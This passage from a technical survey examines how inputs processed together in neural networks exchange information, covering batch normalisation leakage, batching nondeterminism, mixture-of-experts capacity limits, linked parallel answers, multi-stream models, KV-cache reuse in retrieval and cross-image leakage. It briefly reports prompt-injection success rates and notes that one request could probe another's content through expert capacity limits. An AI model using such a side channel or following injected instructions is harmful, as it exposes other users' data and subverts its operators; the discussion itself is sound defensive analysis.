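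If B's value rises from 3 to 5 instead, A's normalised value stays at −1, because the mean is now 3 and the standard deviation 2. Normalising two different numbers always gives −1 and 1 (ignoring $\epsilon$), so A's result depends only on whether B's value is larger. A partner swap that changes B's value from 3 to 5 would therefore not detect that B can affect A's result.

With more values, the effect becomes gradual. Suppose A has the values 1 and 3 at two positions in an image, and B has the values 5 and 7. Normalising all four together turns A's values into about −1.34 and −0.45. If B's values are also 1 and 3, A's become −1 and 1.

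Batch normalization normally lets inputs affect each other only during training. A trained network uses a fixed mean and variance estimated from the training data, so new inputs no longer affect each other (Wu and Johnson, 2021, *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*). The effect during training differs from the influence that all training examples have through the weights, because it changes activations within a single forward pass.

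### How batch normalisation spoiled a training task

Around 2019, most image networks were convolutional and contained batch normalisation. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) used such a network in a method called MoCo. MoCo takes two random crops of one photograph. One encoder turns the first crop into a vector called the query, and a second encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first, turns the other crop into a vector called the key. The network is trained to pick the right key, by its similarity to the query, from a long list whose other keys all come from earlier batches. It should be able to do this only by representing what is in the photograph.

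With ordinary batch normalisation, accuracy on this task quickly rose above 99.9%, but the features got worse. When He and colleagues used them to classify new images by nearest neighbour, accuracy soon began to fall. They suspected that the network was solving the task with information leaked through the batch statistics.

Kaiming He and colleagues trained on 256 photographs at a time, divided among eight graphics processors that each normalised their own 32. The query and key crops on each processor came from the same 32 photographs, so the two groups had similar means and variances. These statistics left what the researchers call a "signature" in every vector. Only the right key came from the current batch, so the network could find it by its signature without recognising the photograph.

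In this case, the query and its key were similar partly because each took in information from the other crops in its own group, and the two groups showed the same photographs. The query and key did not exchange information directly, because the two encoders ran separately.

He and colleagues changed the company:

1. Send the query crops to the eight processors in their original order and encode them.
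2. Shuffle the key crops before dividing them among the processors.
3. Encode the key crops, so that each processor normalises a new mixture of 32.
4. Put the resulting keys back in their original order, so that each lines up with its query.
5. Compute the similarities and update the weights as before.

After shuffling, a key shares its processor with fewer than 4 of its original 31 companions on average, which removes most of the similarity that comes from shared companions. The similarity that comes from the photograph remains, because the two crops still show the same photograph and pass through the same encoders. Shuffling stored activations after a run, as in the correction for similarity scores, could not remove the companions' signature, because the activations would already contain it.

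The evidence for the leak is good, because only the order of the key crops changed, and the shuffled version did not overfit in this way. A variant of the method that takes its right keys from earlier batches also fits the explanation. Those keys were never processed alongside the same images as the query, and the variant did not have the problem even without shuffling.

In an experiment by Wu and Johnson, every training batch for an image classifier contained 16 classes with exactly two images of each. The network came to rely on this pattern. It classified well when test batches had the same structure and it normalised with their statistics, but badly with random batches or fixed statistics. Batch statistics can therefore carry information from one image that helps the network classify another.

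The same thing happened by accident in Mask R-CNN, a network that finds objects by examining many regions of an image. With one image per processor, each normalisation group consisted of regions from a single image, and average precision, the usual score for detecting objects, was 30.7. Shuffling the regions among processors raised it to 41.7, slightly above the 41.1 of a version with no normalisation in that part of the network. The network without shuffling had learned to depend on the exchanged information and then had to work without it, so its low score doesn't mean that the information was useless.

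### Rounding that depends on the batch size

Language models don't use batch normalisation, but a commercial model can still return slightly different results for the same request depending on what else the server is processing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of a widely used serving program, identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of these differences.

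The cause is the rounding described earlier, which depends on the order of additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor computes long sums in parts, and the best way to split them depends on how much work there is. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) points out that a server constantly changes the size and composition of its batches, which can change how the sums are split for an unchanged request.

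Standard software usually produces differences of this kind. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) multiplied the same row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then with up to 63 other rows. With cuBLAS, a standard library for this operation, the row's result differed from the result it had alone at eleven of the twelve batch sizes tested, on every processor and for every matrix shape.

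The differences are small. The shifts Khatri measured were about 1% in bfloat16 and about an eighth of that in float16, a more precise 16-bit format. CKA between the two sets of activations was at least 0.995. Changes in batch size or number format altered only 0.076% of the classifications made by probes that read the prompt's activations. But a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model generates, and in bfloat16 a new batch size changed even the first generated token in 2.1% of cases.

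The neighbours' content does not enter A's arithmetic, although it can look like exchange when A's activations change with a different set of neighbours. In a matrix multiplication, each output row is computed from its own input row, and the other rows matter only because their number affects the order of additions. Replacing another user's text with different text of the same length should therefore leave A's activations unchanged, provided the computation is otherwise deterministic. If B contained a random digit, a probe on A's activations would predict it with 10% accuracy, which is chance.

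At most, one could infer something about the size and shape of the batch from A's activations. Even this would be hard to infer, because the rounding differences have no consistent direction. Khatri found that activations at batch sizes 4 and 16 were about as far apart as those at 4 and 8 or at 8 and 16. If larger batches pushed activations steadily in one direction, the distance between 4 and 16 would have been the sum of the other two.

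Developers can remove the effect with software that always adds in the same order, but they often don't because it can be slow. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second normally but only about 415 when one request required the fixed order. The newer method in *Accelerating the Mitigation* loses less speed. It splits multiplications by a fixed rule, and at batch sizes up to 16, using the fastest split for each size instead made them only 5–25% faster on two of the processors tested.

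### Competition for places in expert layers

Many large language models replace the feed-forward step with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller feed-forward networks of which each token uses only a few. A router chooses the experts for each token. Some implementations limit how many tokens each expert can process per batch, so that no expert is overloaded. If an expert has reached its limit, any other tokens routed to it skip it, and their residual streams continue without its output.

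Suppose an expert has room for three tokens and receives two from request A. If it receives one from request B, all three fit. If B contains different words and three of its tokens go to the expert, and the program places B's tokens first, there is no room for either of A's. The vectors for A's two tokens then lack the expert's contribution, usually a much larger change than a rounding error.

B's content matters here because the router chooses experts based on the activations of B's tokens. Two versions of B with the same length can send different numbers of tokens to the same expert, so B can still affect A when the batch size is fixed. Very little information passes from B to A in one layer, though, because each of A's tokens either gets a place in a chosen expert or does not, which carries at most one bit per chosen expert. Someone who controlled request A could in principle test guesses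 about B by filling almost all of an expert's places and observing whether the rest were still free.

The route has no effect while every expert has spare places, and it does not exist in implementations that process every token regardless of how many choose the same expert. The size of the effect therefore depends on the limit and on how unevenly the requests use the experts. A researcher who tests for exchange in such a model should turn the limit off or keep the rest of the batch fixed, because otherwise a change in A may come from an unrelated third request.

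### Parallel answers that attend to each other

Rounding and expert competition let inputs exchange information as a side effect, whereas Dong and colleagues deliberately let information pass between inputs in a batch. Language models often generate several answers to one mathematical problem, so that a program can choose the best or take a majority vote. Normally these answers are generated independently, so the model cannot use what it got right in one to fix a mistake in another.

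Their method, Bridge, adds a small attention block after every feed-forward step. Ordinary attention takes one sequence and links its tokens. The new block takes one position $s$ and links the tokens at that position in all the parallel answers. If $X_s$ is the $B\times D$ matrix of those tokens' vectors, the block computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_sK_s^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M_s\right)V_sW_O,$$

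where the queries, keys and values come from $X_s$ and $W_O$ maps the result back to width $D$. The matrix of attention weights has size $B\times B$, with one row and one column per answer. The mask $M_s$ blocks links to answers to other prompts and to answers that have already ended. The block can therefore serve several users' requests in one batch without mixing them.

When an answer reaches its 51st token, the probabilities for that token can depend on the first 50 tokens of every other answer. The model chooses all the 51st tokens at the same time, so no choice can depend on the others made at that step. While the model processes the shared prompt, all copies have identical activations. Information can pass between the copies at this stage, but one copy adds nothing to another because a weighted average of identical values is the same value.

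Dong and colleagues trained three models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematical problems. One control had the same training but no added blocks. Another had ordinary feed-forward blocks in the same places as the Bridge blocks, with the same number of parameters. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Training only | Extra parameters, no links | Bridge |
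|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 25.93 | 29.29 | 30.16 | 31.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.55 | 37.75 | 36.68 | 39.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.64 | 29.74 | 30.98 | 32.47 |

Bridge did best in all three cases. This comparison doesn't show whether the answers improved because information passed between them as the model generated them, or because the links changed what the model learned during training.

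A further test on the 7B model helps to decide between them. The researchers had the model trained with Bridge generate each answer alone, which stops the exchange between answers without changing the weights. Its average accuracy on the six benchmarks in this test was 29.39%, almost the same as the 29.35% of the model trained without Bridge. Accuracy rose to 31.01% with four linked answers and 31.28% with eight, then fell slightly to 30.85% with sixteen. The gain is small, and nearly all of it seems to come from exchange at run time.

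Linked answers were all correct more often, and in most comparisons it was also more likely that at least one was correct. Greater agreement alone could explain the first result, but it would make the second less likely, so the answers did not just become more alike. The textual similarity score for answers to the same problem rose only from 90.06 without Bridge to 90.41 with it. Independent answers were already very similar because they came from the same model and prompt, so the score barely distinguishes answers generated with shared information from those generated without it.

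The exchange between answers is also hard to see inside the network. The Bridge blocks improved the answers more than the unlinked control blocks did, but added much less to the residual stream vectors, relative to the vectors' length. It is still unclear what information passes between the answers. One could find out by replacing one answer with another answer to the same problem, right or wrong, and measuring how the other answers change.

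### Streams with different roles

In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) link inputs that have different roles. In an ordinary chat, the user's message, the model's reasoning and its answer follow each other in one sequence, so the model cannot read while it writes. Su and colleagues give each role its own stream. At every step, the network reads one new token from each input stream and generates one for each output stream, or leaves a gap. So the model can start solving a problem while the user is still typing it.

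The mask allows a token at step $t$ to attend to the tokens of every stream at earlier steps. Each stream numbers its positions from zero, and a learned vector added to each token marks which stream it belongs to. For speed, the researchers arrange the tokens step by step, with the user's first token, the model's first token, the user's second token and so on, so that they can use fast software written for the standard causal mask. With two streams, u for the user and m for the model, the mask is as follows (each token also attends to itself, as usual):

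| | u1 | m1 | u2 | m2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u1** | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| **m1** | open only in the fast version | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **u2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| **m2** | 0 | 0 | open only in the fast version | 0 |

The causal mask opens a few links between tokens of the same step, which Su and colleagues call "benign" leakage. That seems right for the training task, because the activations at m2 are used to predict m3, and u2 is already known by then, so the link does not reveal the answer. In MoCo, by contrast, the network could use the leak to identify the correct key. The extra links do affect measurements of exchange, because they run only from streams earlier in the order to later ones. Within the same step, u2 can affect m2 but not the reverse.

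The model must use some of the cross-stream links. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the problem arrives in the user's stream and the solution appears in the model's. A 4-billion-parameter version solved 88.85% of the problems, compared with 89.36% for a model trained on the usual single sequence. It could not have solved them unless the numbers in the problem had reached the solution stream. These numbers are private details of the user's stream, like the random digit in the decoding experiment.

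The contribution of the links between the model's own streams is less clear. In one setting, an additional stream checks the solution as it develops. On a logic benchmark, the 4B model's accuracy was 65.55% with this parallel checking, 65.15% when a single sequence checked its work afterwards, and 62.00% when a single sequence did no checking. Checking in parallel cut the delay by about 40% but hardly changed accuracy compared with checking afterwards. The researchers attribute the small gains on a harder mathematics test mostly to corrected formatting.

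These comparisons change the format of the whole conversation, and a model with a single sequence can also attend to everything earlier in it. They therefore cannot isolate the links. Su and colleagues do define a quantity that could. For each token, they compute the log-probability that the model gives it with all streams visible and subtract the log-probability with the other streams masked:

$$\log p(y_t\mid\text{all streams})-\log p(y_t\mid\text{own stream only}).$$

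This is an attention knockout that measures the effect on the output. A variant of the paper's training method uses it to give more weight to tokens that depend on other streams, rather than to report how much the finished model relies on each link.

Their security results show that a model can keep streams distinct even when one stream can attend to another. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model should treat only as data. On one set of these attacks, using separate streams instead of a single sequence reduced the success rate from 80.69% to 41.91% for the 4B model and from 76.00% to 42.23% for a 7B model. Su and colleagues credit "stream isolation", but the model's stream can still attend to every earlier token of the stream that contains the attack. The improvement more likely comes from the separate positions and stream markers, which make it easier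 for the network to distinguish the sources of its input.

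## Documents encoded separately and then read together

A model cannot solve a problem given in another stream unless information passes between the streams, but it is less obvious whether information has to pass between two documents that the model uses to answer one question. Engineers have produced a lot of evidence on this, mostly while trying to save computing time.

Many services use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to the user's question and the language model receives the passages and then the question in one sequence. As with any joint sequence, the model has to process every passage again for each question. *Cache-Craft* (Agarwal, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of the passages retrieved in one company's system were repeats, which came to over 12 billion tokens in a month.

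Storing the keys and values avoids this work. Under a causal mask, the stored copy is exact for the first document in a sequence, but the keys and values of any later document depend on what came before it. Ten documents can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so an exact match is rare. In the company's system, reusing exact matches saved recomputation for only 18% of the tokens.

### Reusing every document

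A bolder method, full reuse, ignores the dependence on earlier documents:

1. Run the model on each document separately and store its keys and values from every layer.
2. When a question arrives, load the stored keys and values of the retrieved documents, correct their positions and join them together.
3. Run the model on the question alone, letting its tokens attend to all the stored keys and values.
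4. Generate the answer as usual.

In *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, Ma, Wang and Lan (2024) found that encoding documents separately cut the wait for the first token from 3,638 milliseconds to 45 when the input was 32,000 tokens long, including a 50-token question.

Positions need correcting because every stored document starts at position 1. Many current models encode a position $p$ by rotating queries and keys through angles proportional to $p$. If $R(p)$ is this rotation, the score of a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ is

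$$\bigl(R(m)\,q\bigr)^{\top}\bigl(R(n)\,k\bigr)=q^{\top}R(n-m)\,k,$$

which depends only on the distance between them. To move a document 500 places to the right, the program multiplies each stored key by $R(500)$. The values have no rotation and stay as they are. Distances within the document don't change, so the correction is exact, but it adds no information from the other documents. When Ma and colleagues left it out of a model trained for separately encoded documents, average accuracy on four sets of questions fell from 70.0% to 68.1%.

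### Early exchange and late reading

With two documents A and B and a question, full reuse changes one entry of the mask:

| Tokens that attend | to A | to B | to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | earlier tokens | blocked | blocked |
| **B** | open in a joint run, blocked with full reuse | earlier tokens | blocked |
| **Question** | open | open | earlier tokens |

Suppose A states that Maria Lund wrote a novel, B states that Lund was born in Bergen, and the question asks where the novel's author was born. In a joint run, the token "Lund" in B can attend to A, so its activations may already represent her as the novel's author. This is early exchange, in which information passes between the documents before the model uses the question.

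Full reuse prevents information from passing between the documents as they are encoded, but the model can still integrate them when it reads them later. The question's tokens can take "Lund" from A in one layer and use it to find "Bergen" in B in a later one. The model can also write "Lund" first and then use it to find "Bergen". Either way, the answer depends on both documents, although neither document's stream contains anything from the other.

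### How much the stored keys and values differ

Comparing a document's stored keys and values with those from a joint run is the test of running A alone and with B, with the positions already matched. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CacheRepair*, did this for three models on 256 questions from MuSiQue, a set whose questions require two to four steps of reasoning across documents. Their measure is a pooled version of the exchange effect,

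$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum\lVert h_{\text{stored}}-h_{\text{joint}}\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert h_{\text{joint}}\rVert^2}},$$

where $h$ stands for either keys or values and the sums run over tokens, layers and questions.

| Model | | First document | Later documents, first 8 tokens | Later documents, remaining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | keys | 0.007 | 0.309 | 0.181 |
| | values | 0.027 | 0.603 | 0.336 |
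| Llama-3.1-8B | keys | 0.011 | 0.572 | 0.320 |
| | values | 0.026 | 0.728 | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | keys | 0.011 | 0.552 | 0.311 |
| | values | 0.026 | 0.713 | 0.391 |

The small differences in the first document are presumably rounding error, because no document comes before it. The differences are 12 to 29 times as large deep inside later documents, so earlier documents clearly affect later ones in an ordinary joint run.

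A document's keys and values in the first layer are the same whether it is encoded alone or with other documents, because the model computes them before any attention takes place. In *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) find that differences begin in the second layer and grow from layer to layer. Relative to the size of the keys and values, the differences are largest in several middle and upper layers.

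Researchers disagree about how many tokens matter. In *CacheBlend*, Yao, Ray and colleagues (2024) found that about 10–15% of tokens differed much more than the rest, and took this as a sign that few tokens attend strongly to other documents. But when Wang, Xie and colleagues corrected the 15% of tokens that were most important in a comparison with the joint run, over half of the total difference in the second layer remained. Both findings can be true if a few tokens change a lot and very many change a little.

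Some of the difference does not depend on the other documents' content. Transformers tend to attend heavily to the first tokens of a sequence whatever their meaning, an effect known as an attention sink. A document encoded alone has its own sink, but when documents are encoded together, the main sink is at the start of the whole sequence. *CacheClip* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2025) points out that joining stored documents therefore produces a row of sinks unlike anything in the model's training. This may explain part of the large differences in the first eight tokens. Replacing the document in front with another of the same length would separate such effects from the transfer of content.

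### What full reuse costs in answers

Wang, Yin and colleagues also measured answer quality on 500 questions from each of four sets. They report F1, a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, in percent.

| Model | Documents | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | joint | 31.6 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 79.9 |
| | stored | 14.6 | 36.6 | 51.5 | 70.7 |
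| Llama-3.1-8B | joint | 39.5 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 80.5 |
| | stored | 20.5 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | joint | 45.0 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 83.7 |
| | stored | 17.6 | 38.8 | 67.5 | 77.4 |

Full reuse lowers scores by 6–9 points on TriviaQA, where questions usually need only one document, and by 17–35 points on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, where questions are meant to need at least two. This difference is to be expected if early exchange helps to connect documents. MultiHop-RAG fits less well, because its questions also need several documents but two of the models lose only 3–6 points on it, while the third loses 23.

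A missing connection between documents can hardly explain the drop in performance on TriviaQA, because the question's tokens can attend to the answer if one document contains it. The model is probably also worse at using keys and values in combinations that did not occur in training. This second problem must account for some of the drop on the harder questions too, perhaps more than on TriviaQA, since each additional step can introduce an error.

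The main example in *CacheBlend* has the same ambiguity. One document gives Lionel Messi's career statistics, another gives Cristiano Ronaldo's, and the question asks how many more World Cup goals Messi scored. The model answers correctly when it encodes the documents together, but rambles when it reuses caches computed separately for each. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the missing attention between the documents. However, the question's tokens can attend to both numbers, and subtracting one from the other doesn't require either document's representations to contain both. The rambling looks more like a result of unfamiliar input than of a missing fact.

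### Partial recomputation

CacheBlend corrects the documents' stored keys and values by recomputing them for a small share of tokens. It runs all the document tokens through the first layer and compares the resulting keys and values with the stored ones. In later layers it recomputes only the tokens that differ most, gradually dropping those that differ less. The recomputed tokens attend to all earlier tokens, including those in other documents, which restores early exchange between documents for these tokens only.

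Yao and colleagues report that when CacheBlend recomputes about 15% of tokens, answer scores are at most 0.03 lower than in a joint run, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three models and four sets of tasks. Later tests were less favourable. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that CacheBlend recovered only 6% of the quality lost through full reuse for Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA. One likely reason is the choice of tokens, which Yang and colleagues criticise because it relies on early layers and favours the beginnings of documents, where the sinks are. The principle of recomputing tokens is sound, since the model generated exactly the same answers as in a joint run on all 1,000 questions when Wang, Yin and colleagues had CacheBlend recompute every token.

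Cache-Craft selects tokens by attention instead. For a document $C_i$ with $|C_i|$ tokens, it adds up the attention weights that the document's tokens give to each earlier document $C_j$, and those they give to earlier tokens of their own document. Dividing by the number of token pairs gives

$$a=\sum_{j<i}\frac{\mathrm{inter}(C_j,C_i)}{|C_i|\,|C_j|},\qquad b=\frac{\mathrm{intra}(C_i)}{|C_i|^2}.$$

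Suppose two documents have 100 tokens each, and every token of the second gives 30% of its attention to the first document and 70% to its own. Then $a=30/10{,}000=0.003$, $b=70/10{,}000=0.007$, and the ratio $a/b$ is about 0.43. Cache-Craft recomputes more of a document's tokens as this ratio rises and as the documents now preceding it differ more from those that preceded it before. It starts with the tokens that attended most to other documents.

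Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the idea with two prompts. Reuse gave the right answer on the prompt where attention between the documents was clearly weaker than attention within them, and a wrong answer on the prompt where the two were similar. Two prompts are weak evidence, and attention weight is an imperfect measure of how much information passes between documents, because a token can give a large weight to an attention sink whose value adds almost nothing.

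They also asked 250 people to judge answers from Llama-3-8B. The table shows the percentage that the participants accepted.

| Method | SQuAD (one document) | 2WikiMQA (several documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint run | 83.7 | 76.9 |
| Full reuse | 53.1 | 29.8 |
| Cache-Craft, 30% recomputed | 78.9 | 71.2 |

Even with questions about one document, full reuse lost 31 points here, far more than on TriviaQA. This may be because Cache-Craft saves keys and values from earlier requests, in which other documents came first. With full reuse, a document's stored keys and values can therefore contain information from a document that is absent from the current prompt, rather than no information from other documents.

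### Exchange in advance and learned repair

Before any question arrives, FusionRAG, the method of Wang, Xie and colleagues, finds the ten most similar documents in the collection for each document, places them in front of it, and stores the keys and values computed for the document in that context. Similar documents often answer the same questions, so there is a good chance that some of the ten will appear with the document when a question is asked. In one MuSiQue example, this method removed 70% of the difference in the second layer.

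On TriviaQA, FusionRAG without any recomputation did better than CacheBlend and Cache-Craft with 15% of tokens recomputed. With 15% recomputed, FusionRAG recovered at least 80% of the lost quality on TriviaQA and 56–100% on the datasets whose questions need several documents. The TriviaQA result is a little surprising if the benefit comes from facts passing between documents, because one document is usually enough to answer a TriviaQA question. A document may become easier to use when it is prepared with other text in front of it, whatever that text says. Preparing each document with ten unrelated ones in front of it would show whether the content matters.

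CacheRepair trains a small separate network to predict the difference between stored and joint keys and values for every document token, while the language model stays unchanged. In this network, each token can attend to its own document and to earlier ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, a repair network of 159 million parameters raised F1 from 17.6 to 37.8 on MuSiQue and from 38.8 to 64.9 on HotpotQA, closing about three quarters of the gap to the joint run. The model produced its first token more than three times as fast as in a joint run.

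As a control, Wang, Yin and colleagues trained a version of the repair network for Qwen2.5-3B that cannot attend from one document to another. F1 on MuSiQue was 1.3, compared with 24.6 for the normal version after equal training. This does not prove that exchange between documents is essential, because the unrepaired documents had scored 14.6, so the restricted network made them worse. It even distorted the first document, which needed no repair.

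The errors in the keys and values are more revealing than the answers:

| Repair network | Keys, first 8 tokens | Keys, remaining tokens | Values, first 8 tokens | Values, remaining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.182 | 0.604 | 0.339 |
| Within each document only | 0.191 | 0.126 | 0.503 | 0.310 |
| Across documents | 0.148 | 0.095 | 0.469 | 0.290 |

The restricted network achieved 59–75% of the normal version's reduction in error without any access to the other documents. Much of what the repair network can predict about the effect of earlier documents is therefore the same whatever they contain, as expected from sinks and diluted attention. Some of it may also reflect topics the documents typically share. Details specific to another document can only be in the rest of the effect, which includes the sizeable error that neither version removes.

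### Training a model for separate documents

Ma and colleagues changed the language model instead of the stored documents. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on every training example twice, once with the ordinary mask and once with attention between documents blocked. They fine-tuned a control model on the same data with only the ordinary mask. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the output contained a correct answer.

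| Training | Documents at test time | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | joint | 73.2 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary mask | separate | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 66.5 |
| Both masks | joint | 73.6 | 75.2 | 62.2 | 76.2 |
| Both masks | separate | 72.2 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 75.1 |

Without the special training, separating the documents lowered scores by 30–33 points on the two sets that need several documents and by 9–13 points on the other two. After about 800 training steps, nearly all of this drop disappeared. The last two rows come from the same weights, so comparing them amounts to an attention knockout between the documents, which lowers scores by only 1–3 points.

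For questions that one document can answer, the simplest explanation is that the model never needed exchange between the documents and only had to adapt to encoding them separately. That explanation is incomplete for questions that need two documents. Their streams have no contact, so the model must combine them in the tokens of the question or the answer. It is unclear whether the model learned to do this in training or already could and was only hindered by the unfamiliar input. As with any knockout, a small drop in performance leaves open whether the model uses early exchange in ordinary joint runs.

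However, some questions in these sets don't need two documents. *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Corallo and Papotti, 2026) reports that a 13-billion-parameter Mistral model answered 54% of HotpotQA questions correctly with only the top-ranked document and 64% with all 90 retrieved documents. On MuSiQue, it answered 17% and 28%. High accuracy on HotpotQA is therefore weak evidence that a model combines documents, and Ma and colleagues did not report results for MuSiQue. They also trained on questions from 2Wiki and TriviaQA, and the knockout lowered performance slightly more on the two sets that were new to the model. A stricter test would use documents with invented facts, assigned at random, so that the model could not answer from memory or from a single document.

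Corallo and Papotti's own method postpones the combination even further. The model processes the question once with each stored document and once with none, in parallel runs. At every step, run $k$ produces scores $s_k$ for all possible next tokens, which the program adjusts to

$$\hat s_k=(1+\beta)\,s_k-\beta\,s_0+\gamma\log r_k,$$

where $s_0$ comes from the run without a document, $r_k$ is the search program's estimate of the document's relevance, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two corrections. The highest-scoring token from any run becomes the next word of the answer, and the program adds it to all the runs. In the example of the novel, the run with document A can supply "Lund", after which the run with document B has that name in its text and can supply "Bergen". Only the written words pass between the runs.

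With parallel encoding and relevance scores, the Mistral model reached 66% on HotpotQA and 34% on MuSiQue, slightly better than in a joint run with all the documents in one sequence. But the joint run had no relevance scores to help it handle 90 documents, most of them irrelevant. Without the scores, the parallel method fell to 57% on HotpotQA, 7 points below the joint run.

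## Several images or video frames in one vision-language model

Vision-language models treat pictures much as full reuse treats documents, at least at first. An image encoder turns each picture into vectors without access to the others, and a small projection layer converts these vectors to the width of the language model. The language model then receives the tokens of all the pictures in one sequence, usually followed by the question. For pictures $I_1,\dots,I_N$ and question tokens $T$, the sequence is

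$$[\,\mathrm{Proj}(\mathrm{Enc}(I_1)),\;\dots,\;\mathrm{Proj}(\mathrm{Enc}(I_N)),\;T\,].$$

Any similarity between two pictures at the encoder's output therefore comes from shared weights and related content. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, checked this in Qwen3-VL-8B by changing the first picture, which left the encoder's output for the second unchanged.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* that existing models with open weights encode every picture independently. They propose an encoder that takes the features of earlier pictures into account, because small changes between pictures may otherwise fade before the language model can compare them. Some models treat video differently from separate photographs. In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) sampled eight frames per video, which Qwen2.5-VL merges into four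 before the language model starts. Two neighbouring frames can thus mix earlier than two photographs can.

Inside the language model, attention can carry information from earlier pictures to later ones. Because of the causal mask, the first picture's activations are the same whatever follows. If they change when a second picture is added, something else must also have changed, such as the prompt or the size of the first picture.

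### Cross-image information leakage

*Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in LVLMs for Multi-Image Tasks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two pictures, one of beer and bananas and the other of a banana and a coffee container. The model describes the first picture correctly when it receives only that picture, but adds the coffee container to the description when it receives both. Park and colleagues call this cross-image information leakage.

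To measure it, they used pairs of pictures with small differences and asked the model to choose among three captions. One caption describes the picture in question, one describes the other picture, and one merges the two. The model answered once with only the picture in question and once with both. The first version of the paper, posted in August 2025, gives these percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on two sets of pairs:

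| | One picture | Both pictures |
|---|---|---|
| VisMin, correct caption | 89.9 | 45.2 |
| VisMin, merged caption | 7.7 | 29.9 |
| Winoground, correct caption | 71.0 | 51.5 |
| Winoground, merged caption | 9.9 | 19.3 |

The model chose the merged caption more often with two pictures than with one on both sets, and the increase was larger on VisMin, where the two pictures are more alike. But merging doesn't explain every error, because a model that picks the other picture's caption may have kept the pictures completely separate and answered about the wrong one. On VisMin, up to 24.9% of answers could have been the other picture's caption, compared with at most 2.4% when the model had one picture.

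A revised version of the paper uses 500 VisMin pairs and adds larger models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also chose the merged caption more often when shown both pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B chose it less often, but its accuracy still fell from 85.3% to 76.7%, so most of its extra errors must have come from choosing the other picture's caption.

Park and colleagues also give an example in which they keep the picture the question is about and replace the other one, and the model's wrong answer changes. This is a partner swap measured at the output. It is good evidence that the other picture influenced the answer, but it doesn't show where the influence occurred. The mask prevents the second picture from affecting the first picture's tokens, so if the question is about the first picture, the mix-up must happen later, in the tokens of the question or the answer. If the question is about the second picture, that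 picture's tokens may already contain information from the first. Separate error rates for the two positions would help distinguish these cases.

Extra pictures also make the sequence longer, which can itself lower accuracy. In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) asked models to count objects spread over three of ten pictures. Averaging neighbouring picture tokens, which shortened the sequence by a factor of four to eight, improved accuracy in every model tested. Removing detail from the pictures while keeping the sequence long did not help in the same way. Das and colleagues conclude that length causes most of the loss in accuracy. However, the shorter sequence also contains fewer tokens from irrelevant pictures, so the experiment can't rule out leakage.

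### What the cosine comparison establishes

Park and colleagues also looked for leakage in the activations. They took questions with four pictures from Mantis-Eval, a test of reasoning across images, and compared the pictures in three conditions:

1. Each picture goes through the model in a separate run.
2. All four go through together.
3. For each picture in turn, all four go through together, but with noise added to the other three.

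In each condition, they averaged the last layer's activations over a picture's tokens, which gives one vector per picture, and computed the cosine for every pair of pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the cosines were higher in joint runs than in separate ones, and noise brought them almost back to the level of separate runs. Park and colleagues infer that joint processing entangles the pictures' representations. The averages for two larger models are less uniform:

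| Model | Separate | Joint | Joint, with noise in the other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.336 | 0.335 | 0.330 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.340 | 0.366 | 0.353 |

Higher similarity in joint runs is weak evidence that information passes between the pictures, because separate and joint runs differ in several ways. In a joint run, later pictures have more tokens before them, which spreads their attention over more tokens. Any difference in the text before the pictures would also change their activations. Position is a less likely explanation for the higher similarity, because all four pictures occupy the same positions in separate runs, which should make them more alike there, if it has any effect.

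Comparing the two kinds of joint run is much more informative because it amounts to a partner swap. Both kinds have the same positions, prompt and number of tokens, and the pictures compared are always the clean ones. The average cosine changed in all three models, so the activations of later pictures depend on what the earlier ones contain.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average cosine is almost the same in the separate and joint runs, but noise in the other pictures lowered it to 0.330, so the pictures do exchange information. As in the worked example where two streams exchange private details, this exchange can leave the cosine unchanged.

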